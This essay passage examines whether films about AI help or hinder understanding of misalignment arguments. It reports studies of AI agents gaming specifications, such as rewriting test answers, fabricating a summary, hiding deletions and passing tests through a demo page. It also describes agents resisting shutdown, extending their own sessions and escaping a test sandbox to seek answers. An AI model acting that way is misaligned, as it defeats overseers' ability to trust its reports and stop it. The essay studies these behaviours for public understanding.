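# Fictional AI and the understanding of misalignment arguments

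## The misalignment arguments and the fictional AI that people know

Fiction portrayed dangerous artificial intelligence long before researchers studied it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), manufactured workers revolt and wipe out nearly all of humanity. Many people first met the idea of dangerous AI in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Researchers who worry about real AI start instead from the problem of misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its makers or users did not intend. Does knowing the films help people understand the researchers' arguments, or does it get in the way?

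Writers on misalignment evidently expect their readers to have films about AI in mind. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe systems that do exactly what they were programmed to do and still work against what people wanted. They add almost immediately that these "aren't science fiction scenarios".

### One coding agent, three failures

A programmer has a program that fails some of its tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program and compare the result with the right answer. She tells an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself over many steps, to "make the tests pass." An hour later every test passes. She wanted a program that works, and she was using the tests as a proxy for that.

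Suppose the agent opened the test files and changed the "right" answers to whatever the broken program produces. That would follow her instruction to the letter but leave the program broken. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated goal or score while defeating its purpose. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define it as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under whatever does the evaluating. Many researchers call much the same thing "reward hacking", and many reporters call it "cheating".

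Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a case close to the programmer's. Vaid gave agents coding problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code that passed it. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% of those working alone broke this rule. In teams, 33% broke it in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it did so in 4 of 68. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a teammate's successful cheat. The behaviour is therefore not inevitable, but it can depend on a sentence that does not seem to encourage cheating.

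Models also game their instructions outside of coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked models to summarise a set of articles, one of which was an empty file, and checked only whether each answer had the right format. One model made up a summary for the empty file. In another setting, a model playing a sales agent was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by logging sales that did not count. Every model they tested gamed its instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Most of those models are now old, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes that score well, contributes to gaming. In four pairs of models, further training of this kind raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

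Rates of gaming vary widely among current models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios and found gaming in 0.8% of trials for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

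Now suppose that the programmer's job runs slowly, and that her company's machines end every session at six o'clock. At ten to six, the agent edits the schedule so that its own session carries on. It does this because stopping at six would leave the tests failing, not because it has come to fear death. Changing the schedule is a step towards passing the tests, as installing a missing piece of software would be. Staying switched on would also help an agent translate a manual or book flights. This makes it an instrumental goal, which a system seeks because it helps achieve almost any other goal. Money, computing power and access to other machines may be instrumental goals too.

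The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an influential formulation in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument that others have built on it:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of reaching its goal by preserving itself.
2. So agents with such goals are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

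Some experimental evidence supports the conclusion, though it needs careful reading. Thorstad recounts a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided being shut down between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

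Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising, since the models had orders to complete a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. This is a fair objection to any claim that the models showed a will to live, but it is also very nearly the misalignment argument's own premise that an unfinished task is reason enough to resist shutdown. The experiment leaves open whether models would still resist when the instructions are clear and the stakes are high.

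The programmer's agent could also fail without touching the tests or the schedule. It repairs the program but introduces a bug that makes prices wrong on 29 February. No test covers that date, and nobody notices the bug until the company has shipped the program and customers complain. This is an example of mundane failure, which is ordinary harm from a system that errs or that people deploy badly, with no strategy or intent behind it.

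Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed both the dull failure and the gaming in a single experiment. They had two commercial coding agents rebuild an interactive data table as a library (code that other programmers can reuse) and scored the results on 222 tests. In the six runs where the agents had no access to these tests, they delivered real libraries, but with between 33 and 74 of the required behaviours missing. The agents had written their own tests, but these did not cover the table's interactive features. One agent considered a fuller check in a web browser and decided against it.

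In twelve other runs, the agents could run the scoring tests as they worked. Seven of those runs ended with a score of 221 or 222, but the agent had put working code for one or more features into a demonstration page that the tests checked, and had left the library's version unused or missing. Ma and colleagues prefer not to call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate. It is still specification gaming by the definition used here, because the agent earned the score without delivering what the customer had ordered.

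Taken strictly, the broad definition of misalignment would include bugs, since nobody intends a bug, but experts usually separate the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides "malfunctions" into reliability failures, such as flawed code, and loss of control over a system. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from "mistakes", in which the system does not know that it will cause harm. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, but testing is less effective against an agent that edits the tests.

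None of the three failures requires malice. The agent in the example has nothing against the programmer, and the same is true in the closest real cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare episodes in which the model worked around restrictions, and attributes them to the pursuit of the user's task rather than an independent goal. Expert language can suggest malice, however. Shah and colleagues' own chart of risks gives the key driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", and a reader who saw that line first could understandably take it to mean that the AI hates people.

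Consciousness is also irrelevant. The two conditions for specification gaming concern what people intended and how the action scores, not whether the system feels or experiences anything. Shah and colleagues do define misalignment as harm that a system causes "knowingly", but a footnote extends the word even to an "instinctive" bias learned in training. A robot body is also unnecessary, since the programmer's agent did everything by typing. So did a group of OpenAI agents that, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

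### The fiction people bring with them

The best-known films are uprising stories, in which machines turn on humanity. In *The Terminator*, a military computer network starts a nuclear war and then sends a machine back in time to kill the mother of the future leader of the human resistance. In *The Matrix*, machines have already won and keep people in vats for energy while a simulated world occupies their minds. The play *R.U.R.* is also an uprising story.

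Literal-wish stories, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for and suffers for it, are much older, and few contain a machine. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then his food turns to gold too. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a ballad by Goethe that Disney animated in *Fantasia* (1940), the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but doesn't know the spell to stop it, and the house floods. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Many people know these tales without associating them with artificial intelligence.

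HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001*, doesn't fit neatly into either group. HAL kills all but one of the crew, and the film leaves the reason largely open. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, the reason is that HAL had orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake, which conflicted with its basic task of giving accurate information. Isaac Asimov's comic story "Runaround" (1942) also involves conflicting instructions. A robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium for hours, caught between a casually worded command to go there and a built-in rule to protect itself.

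The sorting is by plot, which is only a rough guide to how well a story matches the arguments. HAL, for example, also kills to avoid being disconnected.

### Comprehension, concern and dismissal

"Understanding the danger of AI" can mean several things, which surveys tend not to distinguish. Comprehension is being able to restate an argument and apply it to a new case. Concern is how likely or serious a person thinks a risk is, whether or not they understand the reasons for it. Dismissal is rejecting a warning because of what it sounds like or who gives it, without weighing its reasons.

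A man who has seen every *Terminator* film might tell a pollster that he is very worried about AI because robots will come to hate us. If someone then described the programmer's agent to him, he would relax, because a program that edits a file does not hate anybody. He can be highly concerned about AI while understanding almost nothing of the misalignment arguments.

Someone asks a nurse who has heard the same example what might happen if a hospital ordered an AI system to cut the number of patients waiting longer than twelve weeks. She answers that it might strike names off the list, or book appointments and cancel them to restart the clock. She shows that she understands the argument by applying it to a case she had never heard of. She also thinks the danger is small, because the staff on her ward would notice within a day. She may be wrong about that, but she still understands the argument.

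Thorstad is an example of someone who understands an argument thoroughly and finds it weak, or at least unfinished. He points out that the three steps about self-preservation treat an agent as if it had one goal. An agent might have many, including respect for human preferences, and what helps with one may damage the rest. The conclusion is also too general to support fears of catastrophe. To support them, the argument would have to cover situations in which the agent's actions would destroy humanity's future, and in those situations many goals would be better served by stopping. A defender can reply that nobody yet knows how to make sure an agent has those other goals or gives them enough weight. Thorstad objects that the argument assumes this instead of establishing it. Two people can understand both sides of this exchange and still differ in how concerned they are.

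A town councillor receives a letter warning that AI agents may resist shutdown, says "that's *The Terminator*", and throws it away without weighing the argument. In an opinion poll, though, he would give the same answer as the nurse. People who understand the arguments may also dismiss them without weighing them. An engineer who could teach a course on instrumental goals might still dismiss a warning because it came from a company that sells AI.

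Most studies measure only concern, so conclusions about how the films affect people's understanding have to draw on evidence that is often about a related question. Some think that fiction hinders understanding, because it replaces the argument with hatred, consciousness and metal bodies and makes a serious warning sound like a film plot. Others think that it helps, because explanations can start from a picture people already have, such as a creation that its makers cannot control or an order carried out too literally. A third view is that fiction makes little difference, because people form their opinions of AI mostly from other things, such as the products they use and how much they trust the companies behind them.

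## The case that fiction hinders understanding

People who think fiction hinders understanding agree on little else about AI. Some have spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity. Others study the harm AI does today and wish the public heard less about the end of the world. A few think novelists and screenwriters invented the danger. Their complaints about fiction therefore differ, and evidence that supports one may have no bearing on another.

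### The wrong cause

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that in the early press coverage, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She says that people who try to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have "no malevolence".

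She was speaking from memory when she said "every article", but one episode from January 2015 supports her claim. The institute had published an open letter about research priorities, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes how news outlets turned this rather dry document into a call to protect humanity from machines. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that people often give these systems high-level goals, and that researchers should make sure the systems don't "achieve their goals by something dramatically different than you could anticipate". This worry is less dramatic than the one in the news, and it is close to a definition of specification gaming. But the reporters hadn't invented the more dramatic worry. The magazine later added that it had underplayed the institute's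 interest in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the typical article as carrying a picture of an armed, evil-looking robot and combining misconceptions about "consciousness, evil, and robots". The programmer's agent needed none of the three. To show that harm doesn't require malice, the institute gives the example of people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, though they don't hate ants.

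Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) that Hollywood's theory of "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" is "just silly". His example of staying switched on as an instrumental goal is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which gives it a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

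Russell and the institute agree with the films that people could lose control of very capable machines, but they object to the reason the films give. This matters because people look for trouble where they expect it to start. Someone who expects malice will feel safe with a polite chatbot and watch for a machine to become conscious, but will see no warning sign in an agent that quietly rewrites its own tests.

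If fiction hinders understanding, people who explain why AI might become dangerous would mention hatred or awakening far more often than a badly chosen goal. Those who know the films best would also judge unfamiliar cases less accurately than others. For example, they might rate a chatbot that types angry messages as more dangerous than an agent that exploits loopholes in its instructions.

### Stories treated as evidence

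Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he raises the subject, more than half the time the first reply is about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. They define it as drawing conclusions about the world from statements that someone invented and selected for a story.

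Yudkowsky thinks people treat the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case from somewhere much like Earth. They don't believe the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the series' nuclear war. But as he puts it, "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available", meaning that it comes to mind easily and so shapes what seems likely. He caught himself making the same mistake in a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer. Someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and wasn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

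Stories make poor evidence partly because writers choose plots that entertain. Yudkowsky cites Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successors. Such an extinction may be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch.

Correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a novelist has to commit to details that a forecaster would leave open. Yudkowsky shows the difference with a parody in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true. A plot with ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, has less than one chance in a thousand of coming true as told. When people use a film's title to refer to its plot,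 they discuss all of these details as if they were one idea.

Yudkowsky's most technical argument concerns how much evidence it takes to make a possibility worth considering. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities. He calls the future of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", which makes it one among 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities, or about a million trillion trillion. Ninety-eight bits would cut the field to four, and a handful more would nearly settle the matter. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that almost all the evidence is needed just to justify considering that future. Someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step, and the conversation turns to who would win the war, without ever reaching the many kinds of mind that people might build or how much depends on the way they build the first ones.

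Yudkowsky offers no measurements of how films change people's estimates. He relies on his own conversations and on psychological research into priming, a field where researchers have since failed to reproduce several famous results. The political scientist Daniel Drezner gives a simpler reason why people draw on fiction. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, he points out that history contains hardly any examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and citizens alike turn to fictional ones. He would have expected *The Terminator* to come up more often than it does.

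The writer Matthew Barnett makes a similar objection to the people who warn about AI. They compare AI to alien species, engineered viruses or the evolution of apes, and Barnett thinks that listeners, and often speakers, mistake these analogies for arguments. One of his examples is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that may tear its owner's face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The example shows that a creature can turn on someone who raised it with care, but not how likely an AI is to do so, and it still leaves the listener with a vivid picture of an AI that does. Barnett also lists Yudkowsky's own comparison of an AI to an unseen actress playing a part.

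Barnett would replace most analogies with direct claims about how AI systems work and how people will train and use them. One reply is that nobody can yet observe the systems in question, so a "straightforward extrapolation" from today's models also depends on a choice of comparison. This reply weakens his remedy more than his objection, because anyone who uses the chimpanzee analogy must still justify the choice, as must writers who defend the comparison with *The Terminator* outright.

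An experimenter could test this by changing the story and holding the information constant. If fiction does mislead people, those who have just watched a film about an AI starting a nuclear war should think that disaster more likely, though they have learned nothing about AI. Listeners who hear about the chimpanzee should expect more danger than those who hear about the golden retriever. If the stories don't change people's estimates, they are harmless.

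### Ordinary harms crowded out

Even if everyone learned the right cause and treated no film as evidence, spectacular stories could still draw attention away from ordinary harms. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature and sociology. They mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other film, followed by HAL. The scholars complained that familiar stories present AI as either a threat or a cure for everything, and leave out what it does in factories, farms and postal sorting, and whom it treats unfairly. One was wary even of the thought experiments in serious books about AI risk, which are easy to talk about but may not show "where the greatest risk lies".

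Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public, but their evidence supports this only weakly. As they acknowledge, they studied what professionals believe about the stories in circulation, and they interviewed nobody as a member of the audience. Some of the interviewees' confidence also reflects the state of the field in 2020. One described human-level AI as a question for science fiction rather than anything "we can realistically expect to reach", and few researchers would now say so as flatly. Another interviewee did draw a sound lesson from a film, describing HAL's choice to put the mission above the lives of the crew as, in software terms, "an error of specification".

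*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) provides terms for this complaint. Strong narratives give AI human or superhuman faculties, while weak narratives deal with what existing systems do. Both kinds appear in fiction and outside it. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022), about a voice assistant and surveillance, is a weak narrative. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine produced a strong one in the same year when he announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

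Bory and colleagues mainly criticise the Future of Life Institute, which itself complains about the Terminator. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Bory and colleagues accept that nobody can rule this out, but they fear that discrimination, faked images and the use of artists' work without permission will meanwhile lose political attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* raises the same possibility about defence, where officials who talk of Terminators may obscure "mundane" military uses such as data processing and decision support.

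One of Bory and colleagues' own examples counts against them. They find that strong narratives in AI policy appear in speeches and preambles, while the rules themselves cover ordinary matters. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 singles out uses in areas such as biometrics, education and border control, and makes no clear reference to a superhuman machine. The strong narratives evidently didn't stop legislators from regulating mundane failures.

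Their categories also fit misalignment poorly. The categories rest on the assumption that every existing system is confined to a narrow task and that anything broader is science fiction. That was debatable in 2024 and is harder to maintain now that one agent can write software, search the web and book flights. The agent that changes the answers in its test files is an existing product doing a routine job, so its story counts as a weak narrative, but it is also an example of the problem they file under strong narratives. People who heard only about bias and copyright, or only about killer robots, would miss it.

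This complaint is right only if people have a fixed amount of attention to give to AI. In that case, people who have just read about human extinction should care less about discrimination or lost jobs than people who have not. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested this prediction by experiment. The complaint is not about comprehension, since someone could understand instrumental goals perfectly and still neglect the hospital software that fails patients today.

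### Fear as a product of fiction

The broadest complaint is that fears about AI come mainly from fiction and have little other basis. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Drezner quotes, once divided people concerned with AI safety into those who raise problems that someone might fix and those "who saw Terminator too many times". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), describes the fear that our own technology will rise up and destroy us as "deeply coded into our culture". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, told Axios (2026) that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy.

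Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give the argument in its most explicit form. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme popular with technologists, from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. The study, first posted in December 2025, breaks each argument into its steps. This one runs as follows:

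1. A century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, and people in different cultures have absorbed different amounts of this.
2. People also attribute human qualities to robots and overestimate their intelligence.
3. So public fear that AI will wipe out humanity comes from culture and not from a rational assessment of the risk.

Only two speakers made this argument, one of 38 that Koçak and colleagues list on the optimistic side of the debate about extinction. Ten speakers made the most common one, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Four optimists and one pessimist said that talk of doom draws attention away from real harms. Koçak and colleagues record arguments without judging whether they are sound.

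As an argument about AI, this one has a gap between its second and third steps. Inferring that a belief is false from where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, and benzene is in fact a ring. The same applies to Huang's claims. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he sells more chips if AI grows without restrictions, which is a reason to check what he says but does not prove him wrong.

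The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. Someone who fears AI only because he has seen *The Matrix* has no good reason for his fear, and a critic may fairly tell him so. This criticism does not refute misalignment arguments that people can state without the film. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that "we had better be quite sure" about the purpose we put into a machine we cannot stop. According to *Prospect*, the computer scientist I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, nearly twenty years before *The Terminator*.

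The dates alone are weak evidence, because *R.U.R.* is older than both warnings and Wiener himself liked to cite the sorcerer's apprentice. The coffee robot's incentive to stay switched on is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on any story. To refute the argument, a critic has to attack its premises, as Thorstad does when he denies that an agent must have a single goal.

As a claim about people, however, the complaint may well be true, and it can be tested. If it is true, concern should be higher among people who grew up on uprising stories than among those who didn't. It should also vary between countries; one scholar interviewed by Chubb and colleagues called the fear a largely Western preoccupation that people in Japan don't share. And it should shrink as people learn how the systems work. If concern instead rises when people read an argument with no fiction in it, the films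 cannot be its only source. Whether people dismiss a sound warning because it reminds them of a film is a separate question, and Huang's choice of words may influence that more than the films do.

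## The case that fiction helps understanding

An expert who assures people that real AI is nothing like *The Terminator* may leave them more confused. The pseudonymous writer skluug argued this in *AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI discuss it. skluug admits to "zero relevant expertise", but the well-known journalist Matt Yglesias, whose interview had prompted the essay, soon sided with skluug.

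### An awkward question on a podcast

In March 2021 Yglesias talked to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, on the podcast *The Weeds*. He played a clip from *Terminator 2*, said he had loved the film as a child, and asked whether the danger in it was "for real". Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*. She thought stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and shoot everyone had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone with those stories in mind will find the danger ridiculous. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

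skluug would have told Yglesias yes, apart from the time travel. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may one day build AI that is more powerful than they are, and it may not share their goals.
2. These two possibilities make stories about rogue AI plausible, and they are also the reason to worry about real AI.
3. So someone who asks whether the danger in *Terminator* is real already has the main idea.
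4. An expert who says no, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, leaves the listener wondering whether he has misunderstood or the expert is hiding something.

Piper's objection about loathing is common, and Stuart Russell made much the same complaint about Hollywood. skluug replies that Skynet, the military computer network in the first two Terminator films, attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself, not because it hates them. On that reading, experts who reject the comparison are rejecting a version of their own argument about instrumental goals. skluug suspects that they mostly don't want to look silly. The essay called this "fundamentally dishonest", but skluug later withdrew the charge as too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of judgement.

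The fourth step is a prediction about listeners, but skluug gives no example of a confused listener, just as Piper gives no example of one put off by the films. The third step is weaker than the fourth, because a *Terminator* fan who expects robots to hate us accepts both possibilities in the first step but misunderstands how a machine's goals would come to differ from ours.

skluug also hopes that films can win support for action, and borrows an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. After a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) made a splash, and the effort to find dangerous asteroids gained lasting support from both American parties. This is evidence about concern and funding, not comprehension, and the films had help from a real collision that was in the news. Ord himself wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other dangers, as skluug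 acknowledges.

### What viewers remember

Yglesias gave his own defence that spring in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. Most people will never read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Yglesias admits he "kinda skimmed", but many have seen the films. He thinks the films also explain why the problem is hard to solve. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, but in *Terminator 3* they learn that they have only delayed the disaster. Yglesias argues that rival armies would continue the research whatever any one saboteur did. He concludes that somebody has to work out how to make such a system safe, though a viewer could just as easily conclude that the rivals need a treaty.

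He makes a less convincing point about AI researchers who see no danger. They complain that *The Terminator* frightens people, so he thinks researchers who do see a danger should embrace the comparison. But a comparison that frightens people can also mislead them, which would give both groups reason to dislike it.

Yglesias has seen the first two *Terminator* films dozens of times but concedes that most people haven't. Those who saw them once, twenty years ago, remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as an android who gets into fights, which do fill most of the running time. The part that resembles the researchers' worry happens almost entirely offscreen. If he says that *The Terminator* is about catastrophic AI risk to someone who pictures an android in a leather jacket with a shotgun, that person will "understandably think I'm an idiot".

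His solution is to agree first and correct afterwards. He imagines a safety researcher at a party whose new acquaintance asks, "Like the Terminator?" The researcher says "Basically!", adds that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, and describes a system that was supposed to defend the country against threats and decided that humanity was the threat. This is good small talk, but the film supplies little more than a shared name, because the researcher has taken out nearly everything the acquaintance remembered and put in a premise the acquaintance had forgotten.

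Fiction may still help by making the danger feel real. Aryeh Englander, who commented on skluug's essay, reported that the film did this for people he talks to, who might otherwise have seen the danger as a curious thought experiment. He said they easily separate the time travel and the robots from the central worry, especially if he points out the differences immediately. Englander had repeated many of the usual complaints about the comparison before he watched *Terminator 2* and found, to his embarrassment, that Skynet wasn't so far off.

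### Attaching a new argument to an old story

The idea behind the party conversation is an old one in teaching. A familiar story gives the listener roles and a sequence of events: somebody builds a powerful system and gives it a job, the system does something its builders never intended, and they try to stop it but can't. A listener who knows the story can fit a new case to it. The programmer replaces the builders, her coding agent replaces the system, and the agent's editing of a schedule to keep its session running replaces the refusal to be switched off. The speaker then corrects whatever the story got wrong, such as the malice and the metal bodies.

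Physics teachers do something similar. Many students don't believe that a table pushes up on a book lying on it, but they do believe that a spring pushes back against a hand that presses it. The teacher starts with the spring, moves on to a book resting on soft foam, and then returns to the table. Brown and Clement (1989), in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*, studied four tutoring interviews of this general kind, two of which noticeably changed the student's mind. They suggest that students need a starting idea they can use, and often some intermediate examples to connect it to the new case. Students may also need to work through the analogy in conversation, because a text or lecture may not be enough. And they may have to form a new explanation of how the thing works, beyond seeing that two cases are alike.

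Four interviews are only enough to suggest what to look for, but the list helps explain why the same film might aid understanding in a conversation at a party but not in a headline. The researcher at the party can ask what the acquaintance remembers, and can use the coding agent as an intermediate example between Skynet and some future system, like the foam between the spring and the table. A newspaper that prints a picture of a robot over an article about AI gives its readers the starting idea but doesn't help them move beyond it.

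The evidence on correcting misconceptions is much stronger. A "refutation text" states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and gives the right account. In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies and found that such texts were consistently more effective than texts that don't refute the misconception. One explanation is that readers then have the old idea and the new one in mind together, so they can compare the two and adopt the new one. This counts against the advice never to mention the Terminator.

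It doesn't settle the argument between skluug and Piper. Piper's answer on the podcast was itself a short refutation. She described the robots and their loathing, called them ridiculous and offered Philip Morris instead. She and skluug disagree about what the misconception is. Experts can say with confidence which beliefs about vaccines or the causes of the seasons are mistaken, but nobody can yet do that for every part of *The Terminator*.

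Historical films shown in class are a closer parallel, because they are partly right. For *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Andrew Butler and colleagues ran two experiments in which people read accurate texts on historical topics and watched clips from popular films that agreed with the texts on some points and contradicted them on others. For example, *U-571* shows American sailors going after a German Enigma code machine, but the British navy captured most of the material. A week later, the participants answered questions about the texts. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*, a clip that agreed with the text raised correct recall by about 50%. When the two conflicted, people gave the film's version instead of the text's up to half the time.

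Butler's team also tried warning people beforehand. Telling them that popular films can be inaccurate didn't help, but telling them exactly what the film would get wrong removed most of the errors. In a follow-up study, also called *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (2012), Sharda Umanath, Butler and Elizabeth Marsh asked viewers to watch for inaccuracies themselves, but they picked up just as much misinformation as other viewers.

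If the same holds for AI, it is nearly useless to tell someone "it's not really like the film", but useful to tell them "the system doesn't have to hate you, and it doesn't need a body". The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Butler's warnings came just before the clip, whereas most people saw *The Terminator* years ago. Remembering who captured the Enigma material is also much easier than applying an argument to an unfamiliar case, as the nurse did with the hospital waiting list.

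Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, pooled data from more than 33,000 people and found that they understood stories more easily than essays and remembered them better. This is a good reason to put an accurate account of misalignment into a story, but not to rely on an inaccurate story that people already know, because they will remember its inaccuracies well too.

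### Engineers, officials and everyone else

The most important reply to skluug came from a commenter called Mauricio, who argued that many messages about AI reach busy people who decide in seconds whether an idea deserves their attention. Machine-learning engineers and policy staff do jobs that select for practical interests, and many were already sceptical. If the message mentions a film about a time-travelling android, they may stop reading, or assume that the writer is only worried because of the film. Mauricio thought it honest to stress real differences between AI risk and the film, and thought the essay's title far too broad.

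skluug largely accepted this. The comparison might draw in some listeners and put off others, so the choice depends on whom one needs to persuade, and that depends in turn on how hard the technical problem is. If the companies building AI can solve it themselves, or can do so with some help from universities and non-profits, then engineers matter most and the film is a liability. If a solution needs public money on the scale of the Apollo programme, voters have to care, and skluug thinks they will need an explanation with a picture in it. Other commenters objected that the picture would be a humanoid robot trampling on skulls. skluug admitted that this was a gap in the essay but thought that Philip Morris would leave people with no picture at all.

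If the right answer depends on the audience, a speaker in conversation can wait to see whether the listener brings up the film, but a newspaper writer can't, because the town councillor and the voter read the same page. If the comparison attracts half the population and repels the other half equally, its average effect is zero, and a researcher who reports only the average will conclude that it makes no difference. Researchers will also learn very little from a survey of ordinary adults about the small number of engineers and officials whose reaction worried Mauricio.

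Mauricio's point is about people dismissing the arguments, and it doesn't refute the claim that fiction helps people understand them. An engineer who has watched a program exploit a bug in its own scoring doesn't need Skynet as a starting point. If Mauricio is right, the comparison does the most harm among people like this engineer, who have the least to learn from it.

The case for the comparison is also dated. skluug and Yglesias were writing months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when most people had no AI system of their own to compare with the one in the film. Yglesias wasn't sure that public awareness mattered. If it did, he wanted more films for people to refer to, and he suggested an adaptation of *The Caves of Steel*, Isaac Asimov's detective novel about robots that must obey three built-in laws. Critics could then explain in print why the laws would fail, using the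 error in the plot to teach the literal-wish problem. For example, a robot that strictly followed the rule against allowing a human to come to harm through inaction would have to interfere constantly to prevent the slightest risks.

### Stories written to order

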